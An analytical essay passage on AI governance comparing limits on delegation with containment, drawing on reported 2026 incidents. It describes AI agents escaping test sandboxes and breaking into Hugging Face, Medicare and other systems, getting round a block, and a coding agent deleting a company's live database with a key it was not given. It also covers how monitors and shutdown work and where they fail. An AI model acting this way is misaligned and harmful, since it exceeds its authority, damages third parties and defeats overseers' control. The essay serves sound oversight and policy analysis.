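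*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence and finds that rivals deploy early as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe would be. Investors facing an uncertain project normally gain by waiting, and gain more as the cost of a mistake rises, but waiting is worth much less when the first to finish wins a large advantage.

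*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, because supporters of racing may overestimate the rewards of winning and because one state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. Those supporters treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going faster whatever the other does. If racing does make opponents more likely to race, a state can't treat its rival's behaviour as fixed, and the reasoning that made dropping the limit the best choice in the two-firm game fails.

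Neither paper is enough to predict what governments will do, since both rely on assumptions about how leaders value the outcomes. The main disagreement is about how bad it would be to come second. A government that considers its rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe will give up almost any limit to avoid it, while one that could accept second place has reason to be careful. Arms control and better relations can therefore protect limits on AI, even when they don't deal with AI directly, by making defeat in the race less frightening.

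Some limits are worth keeping even if a rival ignores them. A country that keeps engineers able to run its grid by hand is better prepared for a cyberattack, and an army that can stop its own drones makes it harder for an enemy to turn them against it. In the two-firm game, this means that a country keeping these limits avoids accident losses of more than 3. Such limits don't need a treaty, though a government still has to resist cutting them in years when nothing goes wrong.

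## How do limits on delegation compare with containment?

Limits on delegation set what an AI system is authorised to do, and containment is meant to stop it from doing more. A system can do harm within its authority or by exceeding it, so an institution needs both. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and both companies paused some of their work. Nobody appears to have ordered a similar pause solely because people had gradually given AI systems too much authority.

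### What containment does

Containment relies on four kinds of measures. Isolation keeps an AI system in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other computers. Access control gives it only the passwords, keys and permissions it needs. Monitoring means recording what the system does and checking for signs that it is going beyond its task. Shutdown means stopping the system when monitoring reveals a serious problem.

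OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how monitoring can lead to a shutdown. Simple detectors run all the time and refer anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If those find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Stopping is the default, as with a sunset clause, because staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

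OpenAI also trains its models to be less likely to attempt harmful acts. This training aims to change what a system pursues but leaves its access and authority unchanged, so it is neither containment nor a limit on delegation.

### What each one misses

Suppose a grid operator lets its AI dispatch system buy reserve power. The system keeps costs down by buying slightly less each month, until one cold evening there isn't enough. It used its own credentials and made only permitted purchases, so containment measures would not have detected a problem. The operator could have prevented the shortage by setting a minimum level of reserves or requiring people to approve any reduction.

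Now suppose the operator did set a minimum, but only in a policy document, and the system's credentials still let it buy less. If the system does not follow the document, the reserves run down anyway.

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had an accident of this second kind in April 2026. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts how the company's founder gave a coding agent a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found another key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups. Thirty hours later the founder was still restoring service. He had not asked the agent to touch live data, but the key gave it access. The story is the founder's own account, and IBM, which published the article, sells tools for governing agents, so it is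 better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the transfer of authority to AI and the failure of containment as separate routes to disaster. Blocking an essential step on one route reduces the risk from that route, but people still have to examine the others. Even perfect containment would do little to prevent a catastrophe caused by power that people had granted to an AI.

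### How they compare

| | Containment | Limits on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Engineers at the developer or at the organisation running the system | The boards, officials and legislators who decide what to hand over |
| Who pays? | Mostly the developer, in computing power, staff and delay | Mostly the institution using the system and its customers, in wages and slower service |
| How much useful work is given up? | Usually little, because authorised work continues | Often a lot, because people keep work the system could do |
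| Does failure raise an alarm? | Sometimes, but it can take months | Rarely |
| Can one developer adopt it alone? | Mostly | Only in part, because its customers decide what to delegate |
| How does it age as systems improve? | Systems become harder to contain | Authority becomes more expensive to withhold |

Monitoring an AI system can cost much less than having people approve its decisions. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. Suppose the benefits agency described earlier pays $200,000 a year to run its AI system and employs ten reviewers at $60,000 each. Monitoring at OpenAI's rate would add $40,000 a year, while having people approve every decision would add $600,000. Monitoring would also barely slow decisions. But it would be designed to catch a system that opens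 files it shouldn't, and might never flag one that wrongly stops someone's benefits.

Both safeguards get harder to maintain as AI improves. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as that in its 2026 incidents, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, since safeguards may start with a margin to spare. They also note that AI capability and human control capacity have no agreed scale.

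Limits on delegation look more wasteful as AI systems improve. If an AI system makes as many mistakes as a caseworker, an agency that keeps the caseworker loses only speed and money. If the system makes half as many, the agency also has to defend the caseworker's extra mistakes.

### Did the breaches raise an alarm?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and, from 11 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

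In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the internet without permission, and messages between agents that were meant to work separately. In early July, the security team responded to an outage caused by the agents, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and let testing resume. The leaders handling that response didn't know about the messages or what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs, much as Knight Capital had in 2012.

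OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company already had similar monitors but wasn't running them on these tests.

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. A misconfiguration had left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the firm had realised. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations by the time it published the report, and neither of those two had noticed the break-in.

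In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was doing routine research on public spending on medicine when it was blocked from some information on a statistics website run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer, and found a way in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

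The response was slow at every stage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but didn't email the responsible government agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

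| Breach | Began | The developer identified it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April | 23–24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | A review prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion |

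A containment failure therefore can't be relied on to raise an immediate alarm. But once the Hugging Face breach became public, both companies knew what to search for in their records, and they found more cases. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

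Excessive delegation is harder to find in records than a breach of containment. An investigator can check whether an agent entered a system without permission. But to judge whether a council has given its AI systems too much power over purchasing, someone must first decide how much is too much, and the records will show only authorised acts.

### What did the companies stop?

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run for longer. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Training resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

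Anthropic stopped all its cyberattack tests on 23 July, the day it found the first evidence of a problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and that some were still paused at the end of August.

These pauses were costly but short, and they mainly affected models still in training or testing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept working on products for customers during the first one. No hospital or power grid had to manage without its AI system. The pauses are good evidence that a breach can make a developer stop training, but weak evidence that anyone could stop a system that an essential service relies on.

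### Has a gradual grant of authority prompted a halt?

The closest case comes from Anthropic's account of April 2026, more than three months before the company discovered its breaches. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its access controls and monitoring. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

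A company can react to the slow spread of AI agents without waiting for a disaster, as Anthropic did, though it also had other reasons to act, including a new model that well-resourced attackers might want to steal. Its main aim was to make the agents' work more secure, but it also took back some authority by cutting the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. Anthropic does not say that it moved any decisions from agents back to people.

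Other recent demands for tighter limits on agents have followed breaches. In October, after reports of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for companies to withdraw a class of agents, as they would a car with faulty brakes (Marcus, 2026, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). His proposal would take back a great deal of authority that customers had deliberately given these agents.

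Several US banks have gone some way in that direction. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* cites unnamed sources who say banks are restricting which systems their own agents can use, how long the agents can keep working and how much they can do. The banks reconsidered how much they delegated after a containment failure at another company, though no bank had suffered a similar incident.

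Gradual grants of power probably prompt fewer halts because no single day stands out as the time to act. There is no victim to complain, and no one has broken a rule. At the software company where human review shrank, each week looked much like the one before. There may also be fewer halts because few grants have yet gone far enough to justify one.

An institution can create its own alarm by choosing a threshold in advance. Suppose the grid operator needs 60 engineers to run dispatch by hand. It could adapt OpenAI's 30-minute rule. If the count fell below 60, the AI system would lose its most recent extension of authority unless the operator proved within 30 days that the count was wrong.

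### Does containment withstand competition better?

Containment has a commercial advantage over limits on delegation because it takes away little of what customers pay for. A customer whose agent works in a monitored sandbox still gets the program or report she asked for. But if a rule requires a person to make a decision the agent could have made, she loses part of her reason for buying the agent.

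A breach can also hurt the developer directly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. One source told Hindustan Times that the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' use of the latest AI models, which presumably costs developers sales. In terms of the two-firm game, a developer gains less by dropping containment than by dropping a limit on delegation, and bears more of the resulting loss.

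But containment can be expensive and can slow research. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many projects involving Astra, its most capable new model, had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The developer also bears only part of the harm from a breach. Hugging Face and the Australian government had to investigate and repair damage done by another company's agents.

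Competition can also weaken containment without anyone deciding to abandon it. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, much as human review fell behind at the software company. Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

The failures in 2026 occurred where customers were unlikely to see them. OpenAI had not applied all of its public products' safeguards to its internal tests. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. OpenAI's July breach also involved software flaws that were unknown at the time, so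 using its product safeguards in internal tests might not have prevented all of it.

Containment seems to withstand competition better. Neither company abandoned it, and both strengthened it within weeks of discovering a breach, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mainly because competitors might not pause too. But competition can still leave gaps in containment, which outsiders need to look for. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the reviewers had not verified this.

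Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible, rather than rely on each company's self-interest.

### Permissions and credentials

Limits on delegation overlap with containment in the permissions and credentials that a system holds. A board may decide that an agent should work only on test data, but that decision has little effect until the agent's keys no longer work on anything else. If PocketOS had kept every key that could delete live data out of the agent's reach, the agent's mistake would have been harmless. That one change would have both reduced the authority delegated to the agent and tightened containment.

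The Business Times opinion piece *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that companies should base an agent's autonomy on how easily they could recover from its mistakes. A company could apply this through permissions, letting an agent change files freely when they are backed up somewhere the agent can't reach and requiring a person's approval when they aren't.

### How each safeguard can weaken the other

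Confidence in containment can encourage people to delegate more. Suppose monitoring stops 90% of an agent's unauthorised harmful acts, and its owner responds by giving it ten times as much work. If the agent then attempts ten times as many such acts, as many will succeed as before the monitoring began. Harm from authorised acts, which the monitoring doesn't stop, could also be ten times as great.

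The trade may still be worthwhile, since the owner also gets ten times as much work done. The classifier in Claude Code, for example, did better than the approval prompts it replaced. But a company that cites good containment as a reason to delegate more should separately consider what the system could do with its new authority without breaking any rule.

Wider delegation can make containment less effective because staff have more activity to watch. If one action in 10,000 causes a false alarm, agents that take 100,000 actions a day will cause ten. At 10 million actions a day they will cause 1,000, and staff may start dismissing alarms as carelessly as users approve permission prompts. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

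Dependence can also make a shutdown too disruptive to carry out, so the usefulness of a shutdown procedure depends on how well people or a simpler system can take over afterwards. Banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent, but a bank that cannot process loans without its agents will hesitate to use one. One of Hindustan Times' sources says that banks are therefore testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

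A written limit can also create false confidence. Staff who know that a policy forbids an agent from touching live data may see less need to restrict its access keys. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but nobody had checked that this was true. Anthropic now recommends that testers verify the isolation before every test and also instruct the model not to use the internet.

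Finally, people may come to delegate containment itself to AI. OpenAI expects its models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, and it wants severe problems to eventually trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. Before resuming training in October, it had teams of agents search its defences for weaknesses, and they found flaws its staff had not known about. People alone may be unable to keep up with fast-acting AI systems.

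But a model that controls other models' access holds a lot of granted power. One way to limit this is to let it tighten controls by itself but require human approval to loosen them. It could then stop a suspicious training run at 3 a.m., but only a person could restart it. The company would also need enough staff who understand its defences without the model's help. Otherwise, it could not safely withdraw a model it no longer trusted.
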